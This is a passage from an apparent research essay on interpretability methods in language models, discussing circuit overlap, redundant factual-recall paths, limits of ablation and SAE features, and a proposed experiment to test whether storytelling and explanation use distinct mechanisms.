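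Chen and colleagues describe the 4.1% overlap as close to chance, but random circuits of these sizes would be expected to share about 46 connections, and the real circuits shared about twice as many. The circuits could also use the same heads and MLPs while sharing few connections, since each head or MLP has many connections.

The shared part also seems to matter more than you would expect from its size. The researchers searched for a circuit 20 times and kept only the connections that appeared in all 20 circuits. Of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 remained, but those 11 alone gave the right name more than 90% of the time. Researchers who compare circuits should therefore test what the shared connections can do alone, as well as count them.

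Even this core was not necessary. Chen and colleagues reduced it to three connections that alone gave 86.7% accuracy, but when they divided the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each group that used none of the three. They conclude that circuit discovery finds one of many valid circuits.

By itself, finding a story circuit and an explanation circuit with little overlap would prove almost nothing about whether creative and factual modes use different circuits. Researchers would also have to find several story circuits and show that these overlap more with one another than with the explanation circuits.

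Whether two circuits appear distinct can also depend on which components researchers study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit, so they would have failed a double-dissociation test. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks but less consistent within each task. The same model could therefore seem to have one shared circuit at the level of heads and MLPs but several specialised circuits at the level of neurons.

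### Why a failed ablation is weak evidence

Because networks are redundant, removing a component can have little effect even when the model normally uses it. Removing any one of the three connections in GPT-2 from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or above, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. A researcher who tested the connections only one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

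Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found similar redundancy in factual recall. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they looked for a small set of layers that had to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German". At the position of the name, they gave the other layers activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.

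Each part of the paper's title corresponds to a result. Recall was usually distributed across several layers. It was sometimes non-contiguous, since 33% of paths in LLaMA and 79% in Qwen skipped at least one layer. It was also often redundant, since the researchers found an alternative path for 80% of the facts in LLaMA and 83% in Qwen. The alternatives were longer and ended deeper in the network, on average around layer 14 instead of layer 5 in LLaMA. For about a third of prompts, the start of one path could be combined with the end of the other.

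These percentages are probably too low, because the search tried only some combinations of layers. But Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal runs. The paths might be remnants of training that work only when a researcher forces the model to use them.

Redundancy can also produce a misleading positive result. Suppose that stories and explanations both normally use components X and Y, but X has a backup that works only in explanations and Y has a backup that works only in stories. Removing X would harm only stories, and removing Y would harm only explanations. Researchers would see a double dissociation even though the two styles use the same components in the intact model. To detect this, they would need to measure how much X and Y contribute to each style before removing anything.

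### Can SAE features settle the question?

Shared neurons are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. If one such neuron contributes to both stories and legal contracts, removing it harms both, even if their mechanisms have nothing else in common. SAE features seem to avoid this problem.

The number of features that two styles share depends partly on the SAE used to find them. Different sets of features can satisfy an SAE's training objective about equally well, and the researcher chooses how many features the SAE has. In a larger SAE, one "story" feature might split into separate features for fairy tales and news reports.

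An SAE's reconstruction is also incomplete, which Peng and colleagues give as a reason SAEs do poorly at detecting named concepts. When a researcher subtracts a feature's contribution, whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in the residual stream and could include part of a storytelling mechanism.

Automatic descriptions of features are another weakness. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that these descriptions often broadly summarize the texts in which a feature is active, and that even an accurate description doesn't show what the feature changes in the model's computation. A feature labelled "narrative prose" might detect stories without helping the model write them.

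Defenders of SAEs can reply that an intervention tests a feature's effect regardless of its label. If removing a feature takes the characters out of a model's stories, the feature matters for stories even if it is labeled "punctuation". Liu and Deng ran this kind of test on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the weights to predict which token a feature would promote, set the feature to zero, and measured the change in that token's logit. For comparison, they removed a feature of matched size that was active at the same position but had no clear link to any group of similar tokens. The feature with the predicted token had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 logits for these features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

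This is good evidence that features can have specific effects. However, the test favoured features strongly linked to particular tokens, and a feature that helps keep a plot consistent over several paragraphs may not promote any one word. A successful intervention also does not show that the feature is the model's own unit of computation, since a different SAE might divide the same effect among five features. Repeating an ablation with two independently trained SAEs would show whether the result depends on how one SAE divides the activations.

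### A more decisive experiment

A stronger test would vary genre, truth and entropy separately. The researchers would write four prompts for each of, say, 100 topics:

| | True content | False content |
|---|---|---|
| Story | Tell the true story of how Marie Curie discovered radium. | Tell a story in which Marie Curie discovers radium on the Moon. |
| Explanation | Explain how Marie Curie discovered radium. | Explain how Marie Curie discovered radium, as if it had happened on the Moon. |

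All the false content here is requested, so hallucinations would need a separate set of prompts about unfamiliar names such as Wilson Brown.

The researchers would run the prompts on the base and post-trained versions of one open model, such as Olmo 3. Each version would write several answers to each prompt, and they would select stories and explanations with similar lengths and average entropy at temperature 1. Without this matching, they could mistake a component that raises entropy for one specific to stories.

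The researchers would then use half of the topics to identify two equally large sets of features. Set A would contribute more to stories than to explanations, whether the content was true or false, and set B would do the opposite. With the other half of the topics, they would remove increasing shares of each set and measure the loss on the selected texts and the quality, genre and accuracy of newly generated ones. If both sets passed Shallice's test in both the true and the false conditions, the sets would differ by genre rather than truth. The researchers could find and test sets for true and false content in the same way.

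Each set would need its own random controls, matched for layer, type of component and average activity. Type matters because, according to *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damaging MLPs causes different symptoms from damaging attention heads. MLP damage tends to produce text that is vague, short or formulaic and that drifts from the prompt. If set A came mostly from MLPs and set B mostly from heads, this difference alone could look like a difference between styles. With 99 random sets, the real set would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect by luck.

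The experiment would separately vary the temperature at which the models write new texts, for example between 0.5 and 1. An ablation that harmed stories at only one temperature could be interacting with the sampler. The loss on the selected texts provides a check because it is calculated from the unscaled logits, which temperature can't affect. With two models, two temperatures and 99 controls for each set, the experiment would need about 320,000 short texts at full ablation, and more for partial ablations. That seems feasible for a model with a few billion parameters.

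If removing either set harmed both styles equally, the components would probably be shared, and the next step would be to cut individual connections and change activity levels. If the two sets passed Shallice's test in the post-trained model but not in the base model, post-training would have created the separation or at least strengthened it. If the same sets passed in both models, the separation would have existed before post-training.
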